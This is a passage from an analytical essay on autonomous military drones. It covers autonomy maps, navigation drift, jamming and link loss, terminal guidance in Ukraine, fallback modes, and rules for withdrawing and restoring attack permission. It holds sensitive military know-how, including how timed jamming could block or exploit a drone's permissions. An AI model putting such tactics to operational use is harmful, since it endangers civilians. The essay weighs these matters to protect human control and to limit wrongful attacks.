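Deveraux's example of attacking a supply route seems riskier. The weapon might attack wherever it detected three or more vehicles together, but those vehicles could also be an aid convoy or several families leaving a town.

### Carey's map

Kill boxes tell people where they may attack. Carey proposed in August 2026 that commanders use similar maps to control how much a machine may decide in each place. The scheme has six steps:

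1. Testers certify each system for particular programs (Carey's term for its targets, rules and level of autonomy), so one drone could have a high rating for radars and a low one for trucks.
2. The commander divides the area of operations into cells and classifies the risk in each.
3. The commander sets a ceiling on autonomy for each cell. If a cell contains no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated system may attack a defined class of target by itself. If it contains a hospital, only systems with higher ratings may do so, and others need direct human control.
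4. Each designation is valid for a limited time.
5. Staff load the map before launch. The drone then changes its own settings when it crosses a line or reaches a set time.
6. When a designation expires or the drone crosses a boundary, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

Steps 5 and 6 seem to conflict, because a drone can't both switch to the next cell's settings and fall back whenever it crosses a line. They most likely mean that the drone falls back only where the loaded map has no valid entry.

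For the attack on the radar truck, a map might look like this. The cells and times are invented.

| Cell | What staff know about it | Ceiling on autonomy | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Civilians live there | Attack only under direct human control | All day |
| Ridge | A friendly platoon is there | Attack only under direct human control | All day |
| Quarry | Staff have seen only soldiers | May attack radar trucks by itself | 11:15 to 11:45 |
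| Everywhere else | Nobody has classified it | Most restrictive mode | Until someone classifies it |

Suppose jamming cuts the link while the drone is over the village. It can't attack anything there, because nobody can control it directly. When it enters the quarry at 11:30, it is allowed to attack a radar truck even though nobody has sent it a message. If a headwind delays it until 11:50, it is not allowed to attack, even if the truck is in plain view.

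The ratings depend on good testing. To establish with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than 0.01, the software would have to be tested on about 300 look-alikes without making a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the test. A different model of water tanker or a coat of snow might raise p considerably. The American directive sets a more demanding standard by requiring testing against adversaries who adapt, and a certificate issued without such testing would be of little use.

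Carey notes that life-saving military drones already have built-in limits that hold "regardless of received instructions." In a weapon, such a limit would stop a hacker from widening a cell, but it would also stop the commander from doing so if the situation changed. As a compromise, operators could shrink or close a cell by radio, but the drone would have to land before anyone could enlarge one. An enemy who faked the radio messages could then prevent attacks but not cause them.

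### The margin for navigation drift

Suppose a drone loses GPS and its estimated position can then drift by up to 20 meters a minute, again an illustrative figure. After 15 minutes, the drone could be 300 meters from its estimated position in any direction. To guarantee that the drone stays inside a cell 2 kilometers on a side, the software must treat the outer 300 meters on every side as out of bounds. That leaves a square 1.4 kilometers on a side, which covers 1.96 square kilometers, about half of the cell's original 4.

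After 25 minutes only a quarter of the cell remains usable, and after 50 minutes none does. The time counts from the last reliable position, so a long flight through jamming can use up most of the allowed time before the search begins. Cheap sensors may do worse, since a constant error in measuring acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. An error of 300 meters after 15 minutes would then become 1,200 meters after 30, and no part of the cell would be usable.

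Drift is a particular problem for small cells. A 300-meter margin inside every edge leaves only 16 percent of the area of a cell 1 kilometer square. Yet commanders need small cells to set different limits for a hospital and the empty field beside it.

The boundary should also apply to the target and the explosion, because a drone inside the cell can still hit a truck outside it. Planners could follow the American rule for no-fire areas and add the warhead's danger radius to the margin. A radius of 50 meters would reduce the usable part of the 2-kilometer cell to 42 percent. Deveraux suggests something similar for swarms of defensive drones, with one zone where they may fly and another where they may search and attack.

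Carey would refuse to certify a system for autonomous operation in any cell where its position is too uncertain. This is the right approach, but the certificate would have to depend on how long ago the drone last had a reliable position, because the same drone could be safe in the quarry at 11:20 and unsafe there 20 minutes later.

### When the map is wrong

Carey accepts that the hardest part is designating cells correctly and keeping the designations correct as the battle moves. Civilians can enter a cell after the commander has classified it. A bus traveling at 40 kilometers an hour crosses a 2-kilometer cell in three minutes, faster than staff could redraw the map, and a jammed drone couldn't receive the new version anyway. If nearby fighting sends 30 look-alikes an hour through the cell instead of three, E for the half-hour search rises from 0.095 to 0.23, nearly as high as for a six-hour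 search on a quiet day.

The expiry time limits how long a bad designation lasts but does nothing about the bus, so a drone in a low-risk cell would still need stop conditions, such as the 50-meter rule in the quarry order. Boulanin and colleagues also want narrower target profiles for weapons that operate for long periods.

Intelligence can also be out of date before the drone takes off. Suppose staff see no civilian vehicles in the quarry at 6 a.m. and the designation begins at 11. If three look-alikes an hour have arrived and stayed, there are 15 by the time it begins. The commander would be basing even a half-hour window on information that is five hours old.

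For crewed aircraft, the remedy is to keep sending new information. The US Air Force's *Counterland*, a doctrine manual last updated in 2020, advises commanders to give crews the latest friendly troop positions and no-strike lists during a mission. It also calls for updates on a moving target's location right up to the attack. A drone without a link can't receive these updates. Carey would timestamp every boundary, which helps, but it would be better to count the expiry time from the last observation of the cell. The commander in this example would then have to look at the quarry again before opening it.

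Commanders may also be too willing to classify a cell as low-risk, especially when their own troops are under fire. Carey replies that a named person would make each designation, so investigators could ask whether that person classified the cell correctly and whether the system deserved its rating. Those questions are easier to answer than why software chose a particular truck. But investigators can only ask them if someone notices the wrongful attack. Deveraux expects that in a coordinated attack deep in enemy territory, many strikes would go unobserved and the unit responsible might struggle to assess the damage.

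Carey also argues that military staffs already gather the intelligence that the maps would need. This is plausible for a few cells but much less so for a whole front. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who says drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometers of the line on either side. A 40-kilometer stretch of this zone on one side would contain 250 cells of 4 square kilometers each. Renewing every designation each half hour for 12 hours would require 6,000 decisions, or 100 hours of work at a minute per decision.

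Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by machines, as long as people make the final decision. But an officer who approves thousands of these cells is in much the same position as the operators Carey criticizes for approving targets in seconds. Carey thinks commanders can avoid this by choosing cells they have time to review properly. Larger cells and longer windows would reduce the number of decisions but increase the expected number of wrongful attacks.

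The safer option is to leave most of the map in the restrictive mode and open only the few cells that staff have studied recently. This suits an attack on one radar in a quarry, but a commander who wanted drones to hunt along the whole front would have a strong incentive to open cells too readily. Armies could counter this by copying the rules for existing fire areas, so that any unit could close a cell but only a senior commander could open one. Deveraux warns that troops would rarely get to use the weapons if such decisions were reserved for the very top. Deveraux would leave decisions on the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, to division commanders or joint task forces.

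## What human control survives when communications fail

A drone's link to its operator can fail partly. The link may slow down, drop out for a few seconds at a time, or carry short commands but no usable video. Each fault removes some forms of control and leaves others, so a person who can no longer steer the drone may still be able to call it off.

### How links degrade

A jammer broadcasts powerful radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 meters, and larger ones to disrupt radio over much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones too.

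Links also fail without anyone attacking them. Hills, buildings and, at long range, the curve of the Earth block radio signals, so a drone can lose contact by descending toward its target. A second drone can relay the signal if one is available. Radio travels very poorly through seawater, which makes underwater vehicles hard to reach even in peacetime.

A link can also be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds for some drone pilots in Ukraine. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 to 50 meters in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left.

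### What each human role needs from the link

| What the person does | What the link must carry | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the drone | Continuous live video one way and commands the other, with little delay | A brief interruption can cause a miss or a crash |
| Approves a target | One clear image and a reply | The scene may change after the drone takes the picture |
| Aborts an attack | One short signal | The signal may arrive too late, or nobody may know there is a reason to send it |
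| Decides before launch | Nothing during the flight | The information behind the decision goes out of date |

An abort command requires very little data, so an operator may still be able to send one after losing the video feed. But the operator would then need another source of information to know whether to abort, such as a patrol that sees a bus park beside the radar.

Human approval of targets takes less bandwidth than people often assume. In the 2015 presentation published by CNAS, Scharre told diplomats that a person could approve unexpected targets over a link about as fast as a 56K dial-up modem from the 1990s. At 7 kilobytes a second, such a link would send a compressed photograph of 70 kilobytes in ten seconds. A live video stream of 2 megabits a second needs about 36 times as much capacity.

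### Dial-up approval under jamming

Slow links also tolerate more noise. The American mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the fastest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the channel in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. On a channel 1 megahertz wide, the video stream needs a signal three times as strong as the noise. The dial-up rate needs a signal only 4 percent as strong as the noise. In theory, then, an operator who settles for still images can put up with about 75 times as much jamming.

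According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, interference with control signals has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but video remains an "acute vulnerability" for both sides.

Communication is hardest near the target, where a jammer may be much closer to the drone than the operator is. Suppose the jammer is 200 meters away, the operator is 10 kilometers away and their transmitters are equally powerful. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the jammer's noise reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the operator's signal. By Shannon's formula, the operator's link can then carry at most about 580 bits a second. That is too slow for smooth steering, but a 100-bit message to approve or abort could still arrive in a fifth of a second.

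Real drones do much worse, because jammers can be far more powerful than an operator's transmitter and the radio on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars falls far short of the theoretical limit. Scharre's estimate of how much data approval needs still looks right, but a cheap drone may have no link at all over the last few hundred meters. The practical solution is to get approval before the drone reaches the jammer.

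### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the evidence about jammed drones comes from the land on either side of the front line in Ukraine, where both armies fly them constantly. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) puts the depth of this belt at roughly 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometers) on each side. In the Lieber Institute article, Carey cites estimates of 15 to 20 kilometers and widening. Revishvili (2026) reports in *Robert Brovdi, Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, on Ukrainian Strategy* that Ukraine's industry makes about 10 million drones a year and that the commander of the country's drone forces wants the great majority of them within roughly 15 to 30 kilometers.

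It is harder to say how often operators lose contact. Carey writes that jamming "routinely" cuts the link, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming and disrupted connections, but neither gives a rate. Nobody can work out the rate from the number of failed missions either, because bad weather, moving targets and pilots' mistakes also cause failures.

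Many Ukrainian drones now deal with jamming through terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the last part of the flight. The pilot flies by live video, finds a target, confirms it and flips a switch. The software then follows the target in the camera image and steers toward it. The pilot may still be able to make small corrections while the link lasts, but the drone continues toward the target if the link fails.

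CSIS found in 2025 that drones could recognize and lock on to targets at an average of about 1 kilometer in combat, up from 300 meters, and at up to 2 kilometers in good conditions. More recent descriptions give shorter distances. Carey puts lock-on hundreds of meters from impact, and Litnarovych's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites a May 2026 report that machine vision takes over for the final several hundred meters. These distances may be shorter because pilots usually lock on from closer than the equipment allows.

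At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers 1 kilometer in 36 seconds and 300 meters in 11, so the pilot's decision is less than a minute old when the drone hits. A person can still run out of a building in 11 seconds, but the scene is much less likely to change significantly than during the flight of a cruise missile, which lasts hours.

Longer-range weapons use similar methods. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays the defense ministry's account of drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. The drones can navigate without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, which would also correct the drift of inertial navigation.

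The percentage of work that is automated is a poor guide to who chose the target. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that Ukraine's defense minister announced an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. An operator still selects which Shahed to attack, and that choice matters most for human control, even if it is a tiny part of the work.

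### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller gain, from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. That higher starting point matches the rate CSIS heard for highly skilled pilots working without the software. The software seems to help most pilots a great deal and the best ones less.

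CSIS also found that units could often achieve with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a 12 percent hit rate means an average of about eight drones per hit, and a 75 percent rate means 1.3. But the figures come largely from soldiers and manufacturers, and they don't compare matched groups of missions. A "hit" also means landing within a reasonable distance, so the drone may strike the tank but miss its weak point.

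A government test provides somewhat cleaner evidence. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a target with automatic guidance, and six passed by hitting it at least twice. The bar was low, because a system that hits half the time would pass half the time. But if all seven systems had been that poor, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 6 percent, so most were probably better.

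These numbers explain why armies want terminal guidance, but they only measure whether a drone hits the object the pilot chose. If the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and the drone hits it, the strike counts as a technical success.

### Fiber-optic cable

A drone can also avoid jamming by using a fiber-optic cable instead of radio. Video and commands travel through the thin cable, which the drone unspools behind it. The operator can watch the target, change course and abort until impact. The drone can't fly farther than its cable, which may also snag or break.

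Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Sources disagree about the army as a whole. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, while the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on fiber-optic drones than Russia. Units differ and may count different types of drone, so the National Guard's figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole country.

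Cost is a serious obstacle to using fiber-optic drones. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometer spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its terminal guidance module cost $50 to $100. At a 15 percent hit rate, an army would spend about $2,300 on basic radio drones for each hit. With a $100 module and a 75 percent hit rate, it would spend $600, about a quarter of the price of a 50-kilometer spool.

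Shorter spools are cheaper, and prices may fall again. But at these prices, an army short of money has a strong reason to choose the method without human control in the last seconds.

### Fallbacks after contact is lost

Someone has to decide before launch what a drone will do if its link fails. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarizes an argument by the retired American general David Petraeus and a co-author that commanders will have to plan for this. The table applies the five main choices to a case in which an operator has approved an attack on the radar truck in the quarry and then lost contact.

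| Fallback | What it costs militarily | What it leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The attack fails, and often the drone is gone too | Whether contact has really gone, and where to come down |
| Return | The attack fails, and the drone must save energy for the trip home | The route and whether it can land safely |
| Wait | The drone uses up energy and gives the enemy time to shoot it down or move the truck | Whether the link is good enough to resume |
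| Continue to the approved target | Nobody can call off the attack if the situation changes | Whether this is still the same truck, and whether a stop condition applies |
| Search for a new target | Commanders may lose track of what their own weapons are attacking, and friendly troops are at risk | What or whom to attack |

Aborting is safest for civilians, apart from the danger of a falling drone, but it rewards the enemy for jamming. If jamming cut the link on 60 percent of flights and every affected drone aborted, an army would need an average of 2.5 drones per completed attack. The military disadvantage would probably be greater than that average indicates, because the enemy would put its jammers around the targets it most wanted to protect.

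A drone that must be able to fly home can use only about half its range on the way out. It may also return with a live warhead when its crew cannot contact it. A returning drone could also lead an enemy to its operators, and Euromaidan Press notes that Rubicon, a Russian drone organization, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority.

Waiting for the link to return works best if the jamming is temporary or local. CSIS describes a "cruise control" mode in a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. An operator who sees the signal weakening switches it on, and the drone holds its altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The drone makes no decision about targets. This mode can't help if the jammer is on the target itself, because the drone would have to fly past the target to regain contact. Planners also need rules for what the drone may do once the link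 returns.

Of the fallbacks that don't let the drone choose its own target, continuing to the approved one gives up the fewest attacks. It is reasonable for the radar truck if the operator confirmed the target seconds earlier and the quarry contains only soldiers. It is harder to justify if the operator approved the target an hour ago and the drone has since passed over two villages. A commander could combine fallbacks by setting the drone to return if it loses contact before approval, and to continue for no more than one minute if it loses contact afterward.

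### From finishing an attack to choosing a target

Human control over a drone that has lost its link depends on whether the drone can choose a new target. If it aborts, returns, waits or continues an approved attack, the lost link doesn't expand what it may attack. But if it starts searching for targets, it can attack something that nobody had selected when the link failed.

A searching drone can also mistake any look-alike in the area for its target, while one that has locked on to a truck 1 kilometer away only has to follow that truck for about half a minute.

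A drone that has lost contact with its operator can switch targets by accident. Suppose its orders allow it only to continue attacking a particular truck. The truck drives behind a barn, and a similar truck comes out the other side. If the software locks on to the second truck, the drone has chosen a new target, which its orders did not allow. Planners could reduce this risk by requiring the drone to abort when it loses sight of its target for more than a moment. That would call off some valid attacks, especially among trees and buildings, but without such a rule the drone could gradually go from continuing an attack to searching for targets.

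CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) calls the move to weapons that search for and select their own targets a small technical step but a consequential moral and legal one. CSIS describes a company whose system could find and attack targets in a set zone without communications. The system's software could recognize civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks.

An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. A German company said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. A confidence score like this doesn't show how often the model would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

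Sources disagree about whether anyone has fielded such a weapon. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet combined all these abilities. CSIS's April 2026 podcast *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses the claim that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. *Defining Autonomy*, which CSIS published in June, states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end.

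A defense source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. But the number of strikes doesn't show how much control humans kept, because "AI targeting" could mean that software highlighted a truck for an operator to select, or that it selected the truck itself.

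Jamming alone gives armies less reason to adopt autonomous weapons than it might seem. Scharre noted in 2015 that a drone without a link could still strike a fixed target that a person had approved beforehand. He saw a case for autonomous weapons mainly where militaries wanted to hunt mobile targets without communications or let an unmanned vehicle defend itself. Since then, terminal guidance has also let drones complete many attacks on moving targets, provided an operator finds and approves the target before the link fails.

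### Whether to keep a tether

Some writers call the link between a weapon and its operator a tether. Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that American forces should keep one, and that the preference for a human on the loop rests on more than values. In practice, an operator with a link can stop a faulty drone before it repeats a mistake, call off an attack when a ceasefire begins, or warn the next crew that a target is a decoy.

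The objection to relying on a communications link is that the enemy can cut it. Otenli (2026) stresses in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* that operations depend on links and signals which "an adversary has every incentive to deny." CSIS calls the link the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems and argues that most of them are useless without it. This is less true now that terminal guidance has spread, because a drone that has locked on to its target can finish the attack alone.

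A satellite provider, as well as the enemy, can cut the link between a drone and its operator. CEPA's *Ukraine's Robot Warriors and a Behind the Lines Blitz* reports that early in 2026, Russian forces were striking far behind Ukrainian lines with drones that used satellite links, including Starlink, to get around jamming. On February 1, Starlink's owner, SpaceX, blocked Russian users in Ukraine. Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit supply routes at longer ranges, though Russia was turning to mesh networks, in which radios relay messages to one another. Ukraine also relies on satellite links. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, describes heavy attack drones that operators can control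 over satellite internet from anywhere in Ukraine.

An enemy might also take over a tether. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that a single hack could turn a large part of an automated force against its owners. Torges recommends using cryptography to verify that orders are genuine, and limiting how much of the force any one part of the network can reach. Cutting the tether would protect a drone from false orders sent in flight, but not from those loaded before launch.

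Much of this disagreement depends on what the drone does when it loses its signal. If it needs a signal to attack, the enemy can save the radar truck by jamming. If the attack is already approved and a signal can only stop it, jamming doesn't save the truck but does prevent the operator from calling off the attack. This second type of link is worth keeping even if it works only part of the time, because the mission doesn't depend on it. The drone still needs its own stop conditions for when the link is down.

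Carey's claim that the war in Ukraine has made the requirement for a human to approve every attack "effectively dead" seems too strong. Carey accepts that fiber-optic drones are an exception, and if they make up 70 percent of the National Guard's drones, the exception is large. A 50-kilometer cable can also reach across the 15 to 30 kilometers where Ukraine needs most of its drones. Carey's stronger objection is that even with a perfect link, an operator may have too many targets to consider any of them properly.

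Carey's argument is more convincing for drones beyond the reach of a cable. A drone 200 kilometers away depends on satellites or relays that an enemy or a company may shut off. If the drone hasn't received approval for a particular target before it loses the link, a commander who wants to avoid machine-selected targets has to accept that it will return or crash without attacking.

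## What a weapon may do as its link and sensors fail and recover

A drone can lose and regain its link, its satellite position fix or its view of the target many times in one flight. Its orders have to cover recovery as well as failure, because an enemy jamming the drone can choose when to stop.

### Permission and legal authority

A weapon's permission state is the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. On Carey's map, for example, this set grows when the drone leaves the village and enters the quarry during the permitted half hour.

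Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed rules for such changes in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli stresses that permission isn't legal authority, which only commanders and operators have. If a bus parks beside the truck and the software fails to detect it, the drone may still have permission to attack, but the attack could be unlawful, and people would have to answer for it.

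The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes a "command entity", which is always a human, from a "control entity", which may be a human or software. The command entity can give control to the control entity and take it back. The guide also recommends that a human operator always be able to revoke a machine's autonomy. Nobody can do this over a jammed link, so a drone that is out of contact needs permissions that expire on their own.

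### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite navigation while smoke or decoys degrade what its sensors detect. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link flickers back. If the software treats recovery as failure in reverse, one good reading can restore full permission. Oktenli's alternative is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The proposal has four parts:

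1. Before the weapon enters service, its developers list the evidence that each type of action requires, such as healthy sensors, a recent position fix, agreement between different sensors or contact with an operator. Legal and operational reviewers examine the list.
2. If required evidence fails, permission ends immediately. It returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, independent sources have confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.
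3. Each permission is valid only for the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the position estimate or the software version changes before the attack, the old permission no longer counts.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They jam and deceive the weapon, plot its permissions over time and look for any that return too early.

Treating loss and recovery differently predates this proposal. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommended verifying that a system is in a safe state before it changes mode, unless the new mode is safer. But under the guide, a weapon could lose contact for a set time before reverting to a safe state, whereas Oktenli wants every "mandatory" failure to take effect at once. The effect of this rule therefore depends heavily on which failures the designers class as mandatory. If a half-second dropout counts, a drone with a poor radio might hardly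 ever be able to attack.

The third part also needs some interpretation. Oktenli lists a new sensor frame among the changes that should cancel a permission, but a video camera produces new frames many times a second. Read literally, the rule would cancel every permission before the drone could use it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) offers a workable answer for AI agents that act through software tools. Each permission carries a version number, which changes only if a new review of the evidence alters what the agent may do. In Shajari's example, a trading agent places an order under version 41. While the order is queued, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42, so the system rejects the old order. For the drone, the version number would stay the same if a new frame showed the same truck in the same place,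 but would change if a second truck appeared and made it unclear which was the target.

Old commands cause similar trouble. In one example from the 2021 guide, a drone has orders to return to base if it loses its link, and the link fails just after an operator commands it to fire. The guide recommends that if contact resumes on the way home, the drone and its weapons default to "the planned or expected state", which could mean either firing or not firing. Elsewhere the guide recommends that approvals for targets expire after a time that suits the mission. Expiry is a better answer, since the operator would have to look at the target again before renewing the approval.

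### Hysteresis and waiting times

A weapon can repeatedly gain and lose permission as its evidence hovers around a threshold, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Separate thresholds for losing and regaining permission can reduce this, as they do in a household thermostat. If a thermostat turns the heater on below 20°C and off above 20°C, small drafts could switch it on and off all evening. Turning it on below 18°C and off above 22°C prevents this. At 20°C the heater may then be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

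Two thresholds help with a noisy signal but not much against deliberate jamming. If the enemy switches off the jammer, the drone may receive a perfect signal, which would pass any threshold. The rule therefore has to include time as well as signal quality.

Control engineers already use waiting times of this kind. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes software with two controllers, one that performs better and one that engineers can trust more. After switching to the trusted controller, the software waits for a minimum "dwell time" before switching back, because rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

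Shajari argues that hysteresis should slow the recovery of a weapon's permissions but not their protective withdrawal. A thermostat's hysteresis delays both switching on and switching off, which would be wrong for a weapon.

### Two seconds at a time

Suppose the drone may attack the radar truck only while it has both a link to its operator and a satellite position fix. A jammer blocks both for eight seconds, switches off for two, and repeats this pattern for two minutes before staying off. The table compares a rule that restores permission to attack as soon as both return with one that waits until both have worked for 30 seconds without interruption. The numbers are illustrative, as Oktenli doesn't prescribe a waiting time.

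| Seconds since jamming began | Link and position fix | Permission to attack if it returns at once | Permission to attack if it needs 30 good seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both fail | Ends | Ends |
| 8 | Both return | Returns | None; the count starts |
| 10 | Both fail | Ends | None; the count goes back to zero |
| 18 to 110 | Both return for two seconds in every ten | Returns for two seconds each time | None; the count never passes two |
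| 118 | Both return and stay | Returns | None; the count starts again |
| 148 | Both still good | Continues | Returns |

Under the first rule, the drone gains or loses permission to attack 24 times in two minutes, and has it for a total of 24 seconds. At 100 kilometers an hour, it flies about 56 meters in each two-second gap. It may never complete an attack if it must break off whenever it loses permission, but if it may finish any attack it has started, a single gap is enough to commit it. The enemy could also time the gaps for when the drone's camera was pointing at a decoy or a civilian truck.

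Under the 30-second rule, the drone can't attack during any of the gaps. But it must also wait 30 seconds after the link has really recovered, and it flies about 830 meters in that time.

Waiting doesn't help if an enemy broadcasts fake satellite signals for several minutes, so the software also needs an independent check. With the drift assumed earlier, up to 20 meters a minute, the drone's inertial position estimate should be off by no more than about 40 meters after two minutes of jamming. If the satellite fix is 500 meters from that estimate, the software should reject the fix, however steady it is.

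An operator could restore permission sooner, but a two-second gap is too short to do so usefully. The operator could send an approval in that time, but only without seeing the current scene, because the dial-up link described earlier carries just 14 kilobytes in two seconds, a fifth of a compressed photograph. Sending the whole photograph would take five gaps, and by then it would be more than 40 seconds old.

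The 30-second rule also has a cost when nobody is jamming. Suppose brief faults occur at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the rule requires T seconds without one. The share of time in which the drone may attack is then

P = e^(−λT)

With one fault every two minutes and a 30-second wait, P is about 78 percent. If an attack requires four independent sources of evidence and each fails that often, P falls to about 37 percent. Requiring more evidence should prevent some wrongful attacks, but it also gives the drone more ways to lose permission, and each loss lasts at least half a minute.

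### What each action might require

A drone that loses permission to attack can keep other permissions. The requirements below are examples, and a real list would depend on the weapon and where it is used.

| Action | Evidence it might require | How permission might return |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Working flight controls and a position estimate with a known margin of error | As soon as the estimate is good enough |
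| Observe | A working sensor | Immediately |
| Track an object | An unbroken view of that object | After a few seconds, if it is clearly the same object |
| Nominate a target to a person | Two kinds of sensor that agree, and a link to send the evidence | After ten seconds of consistent readings |
| Attack | A confirmed target, a position inside an open map cell, an approval that hasn't expired and no stop condition | After 30 seconds of corroborated evidence, or when an operator who has seen the target approves again |

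In an earlier June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a machine might reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, because those actions can be low-risk and reversible. A strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's explicit authorization, and the machine would abort if the authorization didn't arrive in time. This rule is stricter than the August proposal, which allows software to carry out attacks that people have approved in advance.

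The June article also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. A drone with permission to navigate, observe and track could combine all three to follow a truck from the quarry into a crowded market. Software that checks only whether the truck is still the approved one would miss the change in the truck's surroundings.

Permissions can also return in stages. Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) calculates a recovery score from five kinds of evidence, including the sensors' recent reliability, an operator's confirmation and the time since the system lost its permissions. The score determines which of four recovery stages the system has reached. A drone might therefore resume tracking well before it could attack.

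### Whether shrinking permissions rewards jamming

If a drone loses its permission to attack when it is jammed, an enemy has a strong reason to jam constantly around whatever it wants to protect. Shajari describes a similar danger for AI agents, "authority-denial attacks", in which someone interferes with an agent's evidence to stop it from acting.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged would allow attacks on worse evidence without defeating the jamming. Planners should instead decide beforehand which useful functions the weapon keeps, such as navigating, watching the area, tracking a target, relaying data or returning to a designated place.

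Planners would have to choose these functions carefully. The 2021 guide gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat switched to its preset safe state and went around in circles until it ran out of gas.

The reply doesn't solve the commander's original problem, because the radar is still working. A drone that keeps watching the truck may help another weapon find it, but it has to send its data to do so, and the enemy is jamming the link. It could store the data and send it later, but by then the truck may have moved. Watching and storing data are even less useful on a cheap one-way drone, which may run out of power before the jamming stops.

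Slow recovery also makes it easier for an enemy to prevent attacks. Under the 30-second rule, a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds would keep resetting the count, so the enemy could block permission indefinitely by transmitting about 3 percent of the time. If permission returned at once, the same bursts would block it for only one second in 30. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, but treats it mainly as a way to restore permission too early, though it could be just as useful for keeping permission from returning.

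A less strict rule would help somewhat. The software could restore permission when the evidence is good now and has been good for at least 27 of the last 30 seconds. In the earlier timeline, the evidence is good for only six seconds in every 30, so the short gaps still wouldn't restore permission. An enemy who wanted to block permission permanently would have to jam for more than three seconds in every 30, over three times as much as under the strict rule, though that is still not much.

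Planners can do more by choosing evidence that jamming doesn't affect. Oktenli would let weapons attack some types of target based on several independent onboard sensors, and require outside confirmation for other types. If an operator has already approved the photographed truck and the drone has locked on to it, requiring a live link for the last few seconds may add little protection. Without that requirement, the enemy would turn from jamming to smoke and decoys. For targets that closely resemble civilian vehicles, outside confirmation seems worth keeping even if it sometimes protects the enemy. A commander could still try another weapon, such as a fiber-optic drone.

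Commanders and developers will be tempted to relax the rules when too many attacks fail. Oktenli wants requirements to specify the process and leave the numbers to each program, because a ship's defenses against a mass attack need to recover faster than a munition circling near civilians. This is reasonable, but a program could then set a waiting time of half a second and still comply. Outside reviewers would need the authority to reject the number.

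### What American test policy requires

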